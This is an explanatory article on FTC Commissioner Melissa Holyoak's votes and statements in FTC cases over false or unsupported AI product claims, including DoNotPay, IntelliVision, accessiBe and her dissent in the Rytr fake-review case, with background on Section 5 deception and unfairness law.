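# Melissa Holyoak's votes and statements on FTC cases about deceptive AI claims

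## Holyoak, the FTC and the law on deceptive claims

Melissa Holyoak is an American lawyer who sat as a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from March 25, 2024 to November 17, 2025. In that time the agency brought several cases against companies that it accused of making false or unproven claims about artificial intelligence (AI). The cases rested mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act. Holyoak voted for the case against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and against the case over Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. In the case of Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, she supported the complaint but dissented from one of the remedies. Her positions in these three cases make it possible to work out fairly closely what she thought Section 5 covers.

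According to her FTC biography, Holyoak came to the agency from the Utah Attorney General's Office, where as solicitor general she oversaw appeals, antitrust and data privacy, and managed multistate consumer protection cases. Before that she was president and general counsel of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a public-interest law firm in Washington, and represented consumers who objected to class actions or to regulation. President Biden nominated her to the FTC in July 2023 and the Senate confirmed her in March 2024, according to the agency's announcement of her departure (FTC, 2025). She left to become interim US Attorney for Utah, the chief federal prosecutor in the state. The Senate confirmed her in that post on May 18, 2026, and she took the oath ten days later, according to *Melissa Holyoak Sworn in as United States Attorney* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Utah, 2026).

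### Deception, substantiation and unfairness

Section 5, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Commerce and Trade*), declares unlawful "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The statute does not define "deceptive". The working definition comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented from it. The definition has three elements: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead; the consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

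The agency doesn't have to prove that a claim misled anyone, only that it was likely to. It reads an advertisement as a whole, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, called puffery, is generally allowed, but the exemption is narrow. In a 1978 case, a seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The Commission disagreed because, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would lead buyers to think the antenna was better than its rivals.

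Materiality is usually the easiest element to establish. The Commission presumes that express claims are material, as are claims about a product's safety, cost or efficacy. A deception case needs no separate proof of harm, because the Commission treats a finding of materiality as a finding that injury is likely. It reasons that people who would have chosen differently without the deception have already lost something.

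Sellers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement known as substantiation. The FTC set it out in a 1984 policy statement. An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so a seller without one misleads buyers about the evidence even if the product works. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. When an ad mentions no particular level of support, the Commission weighs the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. Evidence gathered after the ad has run does not undo the violation, but the Commission may drop the case or narrow its order because of it.

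Unfairness is a separate charge from deception and, unlike deception, requires the FTC to weigh a practice's harms against its benefits. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC set out this test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote it into Section 5 in 1994, adding that public policy may not be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. In the letter, the commissioners ruled out "trivial or merely speculative harms" but said that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, could be substantial. They also said they would weigh a remedy's burdens on society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

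In a hypothetical case, a company sells a phone app with the line "our AI spots poisonous mushrooms with 99 percent accuracy". The figure comes from 300 studio photographs, and the company has never tested the app on pictures taken in the woods. The claim is express and concerns safety, so it is material. A reasonable buyer would think it applied to their own photographs. The company has evidence only for studio photographs, and the Commission would expect much more because a wrong answer could kill someone. The claim is deceptive because the company lacks adequate evidence for it, and this would still be true if a field trial next year found 99 percent accuracy.

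The unfairness test probably leads to the same result, though it takes more steps. Poisoning is a substantial injury. Buyers cannot easily avoid it, since they bought the app because they could not tell the mushrooms apart. An inflated figure also gives them no benefit that an accurate one would not.

Now suppose that the company advertises honestly, but a few customers use the app's labels to sell wild mushrooms as "expert-checked". The company's own statements have misled nobody. To call its conduct unfair, the Commission would have to show that supplying the app was likely to cause injury, then weigh that injury against the app's benefits to all the honest foragers who use it. Rytr presented roughly this problem, and Holyoak dissented in that case.

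### What a vote means

An FTC case begins with a vote by the commissioners, and the threshold is low. They must have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and must think that a proceeding would be in the public interest. A vote for a complaint comes before any trial and is not a finding that the company is liable.

The case can then take either of two routes, which the FTC (2025) describes in an overview of its enforcement powers. On the administrative route, the agency issues its own complaint. Most of the companies discussed here settled by signing a consent order, in which a company accepts binding terms and gives up judicial review without admitting liability. The Commission puts the proposed order out for public comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final, so one settlement can involve two votes some months apart. A company that violates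 a final order faces civil penalties. A company that contests the complaint instead of settling goes before an administrative law judge, then the commissioners, and can then appeal to a federal court of appeals.

The agency can instead sue under Section 13(b) in federal district court, where a judge decides whether the company broke the law. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it can seek an injunction under that section but not money. Consent orders carry less legal authority because nobody has tested the allegations. Under the statute, the Commission can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly repeat a practice it has condemned in a contested case, but it cannot rely on a consent order to do so.

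These procedures limit what a reader can infer from a commissioner's vote. A yes vote without a statement means that she accepted the complaint as a plausible charge and, in a settlement, found the terms acceptable. It does not show her reasons or whether she disliked part of the package. A concurring statement gives reasons for a yes vote and often explains their limits. Holyoak gave an example in her speech *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI* (September 17, 2024). That July, she had voted for a settlement with Arise Virtual Solutions that included money, but wrote separately that the money was proper under the agency's Business Opportunity Rule and not under the penalty provision that the majority also relied on.

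A dissenting statement explains a vote against all or part of an action. Holyoak sometimes concurred and dissented in the same document. In the August 2024 case against the car dealer Coulter Motor, for example, she objected that a count of "unfair discrimination" exceeded the Commission's powers under Section 5. Commissioners can also join a colleague's statement, which is stronger evidence that they accept its argument than a silent vote, though the colleague chose the wording and emphasis. In several AI cases Holyoak wrote no statement of her own, so the evidence of her view is her vote or a colleague's statement that she joined.

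Changes in the Commission's membership also help explain the later vote counts. The FTC has five seats, and by law no more than three may go to one party. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Back to Its Full Five Commissioners* noted that the agency had all five commissioners for the first time in a while when Republicans Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson joined in spring 2024. Democrats held the majority under the chair, Lina Khan. Khan left early in 2025, and Ferguson became chairman. On March 18, 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The next day, Holyoak wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) that the president had the constitutional authority to fire them. A third Republican, Mark Meador, joined in April.

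Slaughter sued. KSL's *The president just got more powerful. Even conservatives see the risk* (2026) reports that lower courts reinstated her twice for short periods, which Holyoak later said had caused "tremendous chaos", and that the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Holyoak Departs to Become Interim US Attorney in Utah* (2025) reports that only Ferguson and Meador remained when Holyoak left.

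The FTC can act with vacant seats because, as Reed Smith's *And Then There Were Two* notes, the FTC Act provides that vacancies do not impair the powers of the remaining commissioners. Under the FTC's procedural rule *Quorums* (2005), a quorum is a majority of the commissioners who are in office and not recused, and action requires a majority of those participating. A unanimous vote in September 2024 therefore meant that three Democrats and two Republicans agreed, while one in the summer of 2025 normally meant that three Republicans did. In 2024 Holyoak could dissent without blocking a case, but her refusal would have blocked one in the weeks when she and Ferguson were the only commissioners.

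### What Holyoak said about AI in 2024 and 2025

Holyoak gave her fullest account of how the FTC should treat AI in a keynote speech on September 17, 2024, at the annual conference of the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Eight days later, the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five AI-related cases that included DoNotPay and Rytr.

Holyoak began with the limits of the agency's authority. She argued that the Commission had several times acted on its policy preferences without Congress's permission, and one of her examples concerned advertising. The FTC had sent mass mailings to hundreds of companies at a time, briefly describing practices condemned in past cases, some from the 1940s, on subjects such as substantiation and endorsements. It then treated receipt of the mailing as the "actual knowledge" that the statute requires for civil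 penalties. Holyoak called this "backdoor rulemaking" where the company's conduct differed from the conduct in the notice. She did not object to penalties where the agency could show real knowledge.

Her reasons were both constitutional and practical. She argued that lawmaking belongs to Congress, and that an agency that departs from the balance Congress struck is more likely to get the policy wrong. She added that Congress may refuse new powers to an agency it does not trust, including the power to recover money in federal court for a first violation of Section 5.

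She also objected that the Commission was prejudging a hard question by calling targeted advertising "surveillance advertising". She granted that targeting gives companies a strong incentive to collect data that consumers barely know about. But it also pays for free services and helps small firms find customers, and most of the studies she cited found that it sells more than advertising matched only to the content of a page. She wanted more empirical research before the agency took a side.

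She applied the same caution to AI. She understood the appeal of general "guardrails", but thought the Commission was likely to get them wrong if it acted before it had evidence of the problem, and warned against treating a few conspicuous incidents as typical. She said she would vigorously enforce any AI rules Congress passed, but that "the Commission is not Congress."

She then said the agency should do four things. It should fight fraud that AI makes more effective, such as calls in which a cloned voice impersonates a relative. It should protect consumers from deception about AI, including "deception about AI's capabilities" and about what an "AI-powered" product will deliver. It should study how companies develop and use AI by requiring reports from them, holding workshops, or taking enforcement action. And it should consider competition and consumer protection together, because control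 of data and AI tools could entrench dominant firms.

That summer Holyoak had voted for an amended complaint against FBA Machine, a business that she said had promised enormous earnings from AI-powered online stores and left its customers in debt. She argued that such deception cases let consumers trust real AI and let honest businesses bring new products to market. She was defending the use of ordinary deception law against a seller's statements about its own product. This did not conflict with her earlier warnings about the FTC's authority.

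She was less definite about tools that other people misuse. She said voice cloning, like other technologies with good and bad uses, can restore speech to patients who have lost it or help a fraudster. As an example of a sound response, she cited the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest in which the FTC offered a prize for defences against cloned voices. She did not mention suing the makers of cloning software. That silence is not enough to connect her position to her Rytr dissent, but the remedy she chose did not target the toolmakers.

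Fourteen months later, Holyoak spoke about AI again at the 2025 advertising law conference of the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), appearing by video because of a government shutdown. This account relies on a summary by one of the lawyers who hosted the session, *Insights From FTC Commissioner Holyoak At Recent ANA Conference* (Mudge, 2025), rather than a transcript. Holyoak, by then in the majority, said that the administration and the Commission considered it important not to deter AI innovation, and that the agency would keep bringing cases where there was deception. She again objected to loaded labels, this time "junk fees" and "dark patterns", and said the agency would enforce existing law without making new law through rules or overly aggressive cases.

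Her new point was about ads that marketers make with AI. Mudge reports that Holyoak was watching this use as well as AI products, and that she thought it critical that marketers not use AI to produce ads faster than they can match the claims to the science behind them. The substantiation rule already covers such ads. A toothpaste company needs the same evidence for slogans written by a model as for slogans written by a copywriter, and needs it before the ad runs.

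## Votes for cases about a seller's own AI claims

### DoNotPay

The case against DoNotPay, an online subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", was mainly about whether the company had evidence for its claims. Holyoak and the other four commissioners all voted for the case in September 2024. The company had told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer", and had promised to replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. According to the FTC, it had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired or retained any lawyers.

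In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2025) explained that its main charge was that DoNotPay compared its service to a human lawyer without evidence. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay made false or misleading claims that the service could check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the owner's email address, and that its general membership included features that it did not.

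DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also agreed not to claim that an online product can do a professional's job unless the company has competent and reliable evidence, judged by the standards of the relevant field. This term covers every profession, so the company could not relaunch the chatbot as an accountant without such evidence.

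Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Commission to add requirements to the order. Between them, they wanted disclaimers about errors, an explanation of how the AI worked, audits before and after release, and limits on data collection. The Commission refused, replying that the evidence requirement addressed the conduct in the complaint and that the remedy fitted the allegations. On January 16, 2025, Holyoak joined the FTC's 5-0 vote to make the order final and send the replies. The order restricts what DoNotPay may claim about its chatbot but does not set rules for how the company builds or tests one.

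She had explained her September vote in a short *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Khan joined. As in her speech the week before, she argued that stopping deception lets consumers trust AI products and lets honest firms compete. Her reasoning is presumably that a company that pays to test its legal software and advertises its modest results will lose customers to a rival that skips the tests and promises a robot lawyer.

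Holyoak used most of the statement, though, to make clear that the FTC was not telling consumers to hire expensive professionals, or telling companies not to compete with "high-priced lawyers". She hoped that AI would make many services cheaper and more convenient. In a footnote she pointed to the "legal regulatory sandbox" in Utah, where she had been solicitor general. The sandbox is meant to give people affordable legal services by letting authorised businesses try new methods and business models that the ordinary rules might not allow. Holyoak cited it only as a comparison and did not suggest that DoNotPay would have qualified, but the example shows that she saw no conflict between opening up the legal market and punishing false advertising in it.

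Khan signed even though she and Holyoak took opposite sides that same day on Rytr, the fifth case in the sweep. They did agree on why the FTC should act when a company misdescribes its own AI product.

Ferguson also voted for the DoNotPay case, but his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) was harder on the company. He pointed out that a glowing quotation on its website, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people. He also warned that customers who relied on bad contracts and court filings could face ruinous consequences.

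He wrote mainly to limit what the vote meant. He said the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as everyone else, and that Congress had given it no power to regulate AI as such. He was also not endorsing the State Bar of California's claim that DoNotPay had practised law without authorisation. He doubted that aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" would help the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

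Holyoak and Ferguson both welcomed cheap, honestly advertised legal software. In her statement, Holyoak did not argue that the FTC lacks power over AI, although she had made a similar argument in her speech eight days earlier. Leaving it out may have made the statement easier for Khan to join.

### The online-store schemes

Three other cases in Operation AI Comply concerned businesses that offered to set people up with profitable online stores. The Commission approved each 5-0. Holyoak also voted for a similar case against Click Profit in March 2025, when the Commission had four members and voted 4-0.

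| Scheme | AI in the sales pitch | Alleged cost to customers | Judgment in the 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | "Cutting edge" AI tools would help customers quickly earn thousands of dollars a month | At least $25 million in total | $25 million |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Customers could use the "power of artificial intelligence" to start a million-dollar business | Almost $2,000 for training, or up to $35,000 for a store | $9.8 million |
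| FBA Machine | "AI-powered" tools would help price products and maximise profits | More than $15.9 million in total | $15.7 million |
| Click Profit | A proprietary AI system would generate "passive income" | At least $45,000 each in fees, plus inventory | $13.6 million against one group of defendants and $7.3 million against another |

The main allegation in all four cases was about earnings. The sellers cited AI to explain how someone with no experience could make so much money with so little work. FBA Machine's history suggests that the scheme did not depend on AI. According to the FTC, the owner started in 2021 under the name Passive Scaling and changed the name in 2023 after customers demanded refunds and sued. The claims about AI-powered tools appeared in the marketing under the new name. A baseless promise of $100,000 a month is deceptive whether the seller credits software or a team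 of experts, so these votes reveal less about Holyoak's approach to AI than her vote on DoNotPay does.

The Click Profit case is closer to being about AI itself, because the FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed to use advanced AI. The FTC also alleged that more than a fifth of the company's Amazon stores earned nothing after Amazon's fees, and that another third had lifetime gross sales of less than $2,500. Amazon had blocked, suspended or terminated about 95 percent of the company's stores there.

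The cases against Ascend, Click Profit, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all ended in settlements that the Commission approved 3-0 and that permanently banned the operators from selling business opportunities. Click Profit's operators also agreed not to make false claims about using AI. The FTC suspended part of each judgment because the defendants could not pay, so customers could recover less than the full amount. Each defendant had to hand over assets, including rental properties and luxury watches in the Ecommerce Empire Builders case. Under all four settlements, the full judgment falls due if the defendants lied about their finances.

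### IntelliVision and the meaning of "bias"

In December 2024 the Commission voted 5-0 for a complaint against IntelliVision and a settlement with the company, whose facial recognition software is used in home security systems and smart home panels. The table lists the four claims the FTC challenged and its allegation against each, based on the agency's announcement and Ferguson's summary of the complaint.

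| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| Its accuracy was among the highest on the market | It was not among the 100 best algorithms in US government tests |
| It had trained the software on millions of faces | It had used images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-generated variants of them |
| The software had "zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed substantially by sex and race |
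| A photo or video could not fool the software | The company lacked adequate evidence |

IntelliVision's ranking depends somewhat on the test. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company's latest software ranked outside the top 100 at one-to-one matching, which checks whether two images show the same person. An older IntelliVision algorithm ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of one-to-many matching, which searches for a face in a collection.

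The claim about bias was harder to judge because people disagree about what makes software biased. In his IntelliVision *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson wrote that unequal error rates are one possible definition and not necessarily the best. Others might depend on whether the developers meant to discriminate, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities in training, or whether a disparity reflects something real that they cannot affordably correct. Ferguson did not choose a definition. He argued that IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, and so needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable consumer might give it. One such meaning was equal error rates, which the software did not have.

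For example, suppose a company tests a face-recognition door lock on 1,000 residents and 1,000 strangers of each sex. Among the men, the lock wrongly shuts out 10 residents and admits 30 strangers. Among the women, it wrongly shuts out 30 residents and admits 10 strangers. The lock makes 40 mistakes in 2,000 attempts for each sex, so it is 98 percent accurate for both.

The company now advertises "zero gender bias". The claim is true if it means equal overall accuracy, and it may be true if it means that the developers did not intend to favour either sex. But a woman who buys the lock could reasonably take it to mean that she is no more likely than a man to be locked out of her own home, when she is three times as likely. Since one reasonable meaning is false, the claim is deceptive. The company could avoid the problem by advertising "98 percent accurate overall for both men and women", and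 it would be wise to publish the two kinds of error separately.

Ferguson was applying the FTC's existing rule on ambiguous claims, and Holyoak may well have agreed with him. But she neither joined his statement nor wrote her own, so her vote does not show how she would define bias or whether she shared his worry that people might take the case as an official definition. A month later, in the accessiBe case, she did adopt his reasoning by signing his statement.

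The settlement resembled DoNotPay's but required no payment. IntelliVision agreed not to misrepresent its software and not to make claims about its accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without competent and reliable testing.

### accessiBe

The company accessiBe sold accessWidget, an AI plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, technical criteria for making sites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that the plug-in did not make all customers' sites comply. It also alleged that accessiBe had disguised promotional articles as independent reviews and failed to disclose its connections to the reviewers. Ferguson described the reviews as "bought and paid for".

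In January 2025, the Commission voted 5-0 to accept a settlement that would require accessiBe to pay $1 million, disclose its connections to reviewers, and stop claiming without evidence that its automated products could make any site compliant. The FTC made the order final that April by a vote of 3-0.

The accessiBe case offers better evidence of Holyoak's reasoning because she joined Ferguson's statement, also titled *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The statement addresses one part of the complaint, the FTC's allegation that accessiBe had not adequately disclosed that a subscription to accessWidget covers only a single web domain. Many sites rely on other companies' domains for essential functions. A hotel, for example, may send guests to a booking company's site to reserve a room, and the plug-in would work on the hotel's pages but not on the booking pages.

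That charge could imply that the hotel has a legal duty to make sure the booking pages are accessible. Ferguson and Holyoak took no position on whether the Americans with Disabilities Act or the guidelines impose such a duty. Ferguson wrote that Congress had given other agencies the job of interpreting the Act. He could still support the deception count because the allegations that accessWidget failed on customers' own domains were sufficient.

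Ferguson had done something similar in DoNotPay, when he voted to act against the false advertising without endorsing the California bar's view of who may practise law. Holyoak joined a similar reservation in accessiBe, which fits her general argument that the FTC should keep to the powers Congress gave it. She still voted for the whole settlement.

### Other votes in 2024 and 2025

Before Operation AI Comply, Holyoak had supported a case involving an AI claim. In July 2024, the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office acted against NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. The FTC alleged that NGL sent its users fake messages, such as "are you straight?", and sold them subscriptions that would supposedly reveal the sender. It also alleged that NGL falsely claimed to use AI to moderate content. The company and two founders agreed to pay $5 million and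 to stop offering the app to anyone under 18.

In her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) in the NGL case, Holyoak called the conduct "truly despicable" and strongly supported the settlement. She based her support on the fake messages and the vulnerability of children. She mentioned that cyberbullying was rife on the app despite NGL's claim to filter it out, but she did not mention AI.

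Her reservations are more useful for understanding her later votes. She supported the complaint's unfairness count over marketing the app to minors, but only on the specific facts. She wrote that marketing an anonymous app to teenagers is not always unfair, and gave the example of an app that lets them ask where to get mental health treatment. She was also uncomfortable holding executives personally liable just because they oversaw a legitimate business. She had no such doubts about the NGL founders, who allegedly knew about the fake messages and took an active part.

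She also joined Ferguson's longer NGL statement, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). Ferguson fully supported the charges over the fake messages but called the unfairness count a "novel theory". He argued that a general ban on offering anonymous messaging to minors would raise serious free-speech problems. Holyoak therefore had no objection to charging the company over its lies, but wanted clear limits on the unfairness count, which might otherwise reach a whole type of product.

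The announcements of the 2025 cases give vote totals without names. The totals match the number of commissioners then in office, so Holyoak must have voted yes. She issued no statement with either of the following votes.

The plainest of these cases is against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose content found that it was 53 percent accurate, which is close to the accuracy of a coin flip. The agency alleged that this was because Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while telling customers that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the Federal Register (2025) notice of the settlement, the accuracy claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

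The advertised accuracy figure could be deceptive even if the detector does well on student essays, because a customer checking a blog post would expect the figure to apply to blog posts. The FTC accepted the settlement 3-0 in April 2025 and approved the final order by the same vote in August. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for its accuracy claims when it makes them, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement.

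Holyoak joined the 3-0 vote in August 2025 to bring a case against Air AI over claims about what its product could do and what its buyers would earn. The company advertised "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service representatives, and sold it with business coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleged that customers, many of them small business owners, lost as much as $250,000, and that the company rarely honoured its refund guarantees. It brought the case under Section 5 and its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. Holyoak had left the Commission by the time the case settled.

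### Cases since Holyoak left

The FTC has kept bringing and settling cases about AI claims in 2026. In January it announced a settlement with Growth Cave, an operation that it said had cost consumers nearly $50 million. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Growth Cave's pitch included misrepresentations about its "AI software". In March the FTC voted 2-0 to settle with Air AI, with a judgment of $18 million of which the operators had to pay only $50,000. In May it brought a case against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, which had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up relevant conversations from smart devices and target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the firms collected no voice data and simply resold email lists at a large markup. It also charged the two smaller firms with providing Cox with the "means and instrumentalities"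 of deception, because they had supplied it with misleading marketing material. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth case over false or unsupported AI claims since 2024, and notes that seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC (2026) made the orders final in August, with payments totalling $930,000. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that Ferguson and Meador, the only remaining commissioners, both voted yes.

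## The Rytr dissent: when a tool could be misused by others

Rytr was the only one of the five companies in Operation AI Comply that the FTC did not accuse of misleading its own customers. It sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts, story plots and search advertisements. The FTC objected to only one, "Testimonial & Review", because customers could use it to produce fake reviews in bulk. In September 2024 the three Democratic commissioners voted for the case, and Holyoak and Ferguson voted against it.

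### The majority's case

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user of the review tool picked a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried" and a level of "creativity", entered a few keywords, and got up to three reviews containing details the user had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The review praised the shampoo because the writer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and received a review by a supposed roofer who had used the company for over two years. The FTC argued that reviews like these would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them.

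The FTC's best evidence came from Rytr's records. Since the tool's launch in April 2021, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of more than 50 an hour. A third, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name.

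The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied its customers with the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, and that selling the tool was an unfair practice. It argued that shoppers could not tell the reviews from real ones, so they would waste money on bad products while honest businesses lost sales. It also alleged that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or almost none. This claim mattered to both charges because, if it was true, the tool had no benefits to weigh against the harm and resembled products that courts had already condemned as useful only for deception.

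Rytr paid nothing under the settlement. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned it for twenty years from selling or advertising any service "dedicated to" generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn its review-generating tool. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the order, pointed out that it did not restrict the company's other writing tools, including several for marketing.

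### Holyoak's objections

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Ferguson joined, opens by criticising the use of settlements to advance legal theories that a court would probably reject. Holyoak argued that the agency can advance a weak theory more easily outside court, and that other companies that read the settlement may change their conduct for fear that the FTC will pursue them next. She had made a similar point that August about Coulter Motor, noting that the FTC had asserted its "unfair discrimination" theory only in consent orders.

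The criticism fits Rytr because no judge ruled on the theory in that case. But Holyoak voted the same day for the DoNotPay settlement, which no judge tested either. Her objection therefore depends on showing that the theory against Rytr was bad, which she tried to do in the rest of the statement.

She argued next that the injury was speculative. The FTC had not alleged that anyone posted a review written with Rytr. It had assumed that customers copied the drafts onto the internet without correcting them. She reasoned that if injury was likely, the agency should have been able to find at least one false review that had reached consumers.

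The statute does not strictly require actual injury, because it covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury. Consumer Reports (2024), which also supported the settlement, made this point in its comment to the FTC. How likely the injury must be is less clear. In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, Judge McKeown (2010) wrote for a federal appeals court in California that "a significant risk of concrete harm" can be enough. In 2016, a different appeals court temporarily blocked an FTC data-security order against the company LabMD. According to Inside Privacy's *Appellate Court Stays Enforcement of FTC's LabMD Order*, the judges doubted that "likely" could mean a significant risk when its natural meaning was "probable". IAPP's *US Appeals Court Narrows FTC's Unfair Standard in LabMD Case* reports that the FTC considered Section 5 preventive and believed it need not wait for known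 harm.

The heaviest users probably meet even the stricter standard. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that without meaning to post some of them. Holyoak did not mention that subscriber. In a footnote she granted that the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used", but said the FTC had no facts showing that any of them had reached consumers.

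She was more persuasive about the smaller numbers. As she noted, the FTC did not say how long the 630 subscribers took to generate a hundred reviews each, and a hundred over two years is only about one a week. The FTC also didn't say how many subscribers Rytr had. The company's revenue was $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, and its most expensive plan cost $29 a month. If all the revenue came from subscriptions, Rytr had at least 10,900 paying customers on average that year, and the 630 were less than 6 percent of them. The records are good evidence that some customers were preparing fake reviews in bulk, but they show almost nothing about what the other customers were doing.

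That gap matters more for the objection Holyoak considered most significant, that the FTC had ignored the tool's benefits. The tool saves time and effort, and may lead people to post honest reviews they would not otherwise have written. She even saw value in the invented details. A dog owner might read in a draft that the shampoo had reduced shedding, remember that their own dog was now shedding more, and correct the review to say so. Other shoppers would then learn about a drawback the owner had not thought to mention.

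Consumer Reports found it "incredibly unlikely" that people would use Rytr to write honest reviews. A review is meant to pass on the writer's own experience, so an honest user would have to delete most of the draft and start again. An archived page from Rytr's website described how to create a review in four steps, none of which was editing. Truth in Advertising added that consumers have no financial reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, and that Rytr seemed to market itself to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs.

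Holyoak drew the opposite conclusion from the tool's design, asking why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it expected customers to post them blindly. But three versions would be equally useful to someone who wanted three fake reviews.

Holyoak was right to object that the FTC had offered no evidence about ordinary users when it asserted that the tool had no legitimate benefits. Even if the FTC had properly weighed benefits against harms, the result might still have gone against Rytr. Her example of a dog owner who might want one draft doesn't explain why 24 subscribers each wanted more than 10,000.

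She also argued that the ban was too broad even if Rytr had broken the law, because it removed a useful product to stop some customers from misusing it. The usage numbers support her, since much of the danger came from volume. Consumer Reports itself wrote that Rytr should have limited how many reviews one user could generate. A cap of twenty a month, for example, would have stopped the handbag subscriber without affecting the dog owner. But Holyoak did not propose a cap, and a cap would not have answered the FTC's objection that even a single draft contained invented facts.

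### Means and instrumentalities

Holyoak's last objection was to the deception charge, because the FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself misrepresented anything. Customers chose a review's tone, whether it would be favourable, and whether to edit or post it. She kept this part short because she had also joined the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), which deals with the charge in detail.

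The FTC's theory against Rytr goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court decision written by Justice Brandeis. Winsted sold underwear in boxes with labels such as "Natural Wool" and "Gray Wool", but none of it was all wool, and much of it contained only a small percentage. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew what the labels meant. The Court held it responsible anyway because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers.

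According to Ferguson, the FTC had traditionally used the theory in two kinds of case. In the first, the product was itself deceptive or had no purpose except to help someone break Section 5, such as mislabelled art or the "punch boards" manufacturers made for shops to use in illegal lotteries. In the second, the supplier wrote false marketing material and someone else repeated it to consumers, as in pyramid schemes. The later charge against Cox Media Group's two suppliers is of the second kind.

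Ferguson thought Rytr's tool fitted neither description. A customer could use it to write an honest review or a false one, as they could with a pencil, printer or word processor. He wrote that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, but he had seen no evidence of that and thought it implausible.

He argued that a company whose tool has lawful uses can still be liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the tool to break Section 5. His main precedent was *Waltham Watch*, in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm, knew that the firm was using it to mislead buyers about who had made the firm's clocks, and did nothing. He also cited the FTC's recent rule against impersonating businesses and government. The agency had dropped a means-and-instrumentalities provision from that rule after commenters warned that it would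 punish suppliers who knew nothing of the fraud. The agency then proposed a new version that applied only if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, of the intended use.

Copyright law makes a similar distinction. Ferguson pointed out that the Supreme Court had protected the sale of Betamax video recorders, which had lawful uses but could also be used to copy television programmes illegally. The Court later held that companies could be liable if they distributed file-sharing software to promote infringement.

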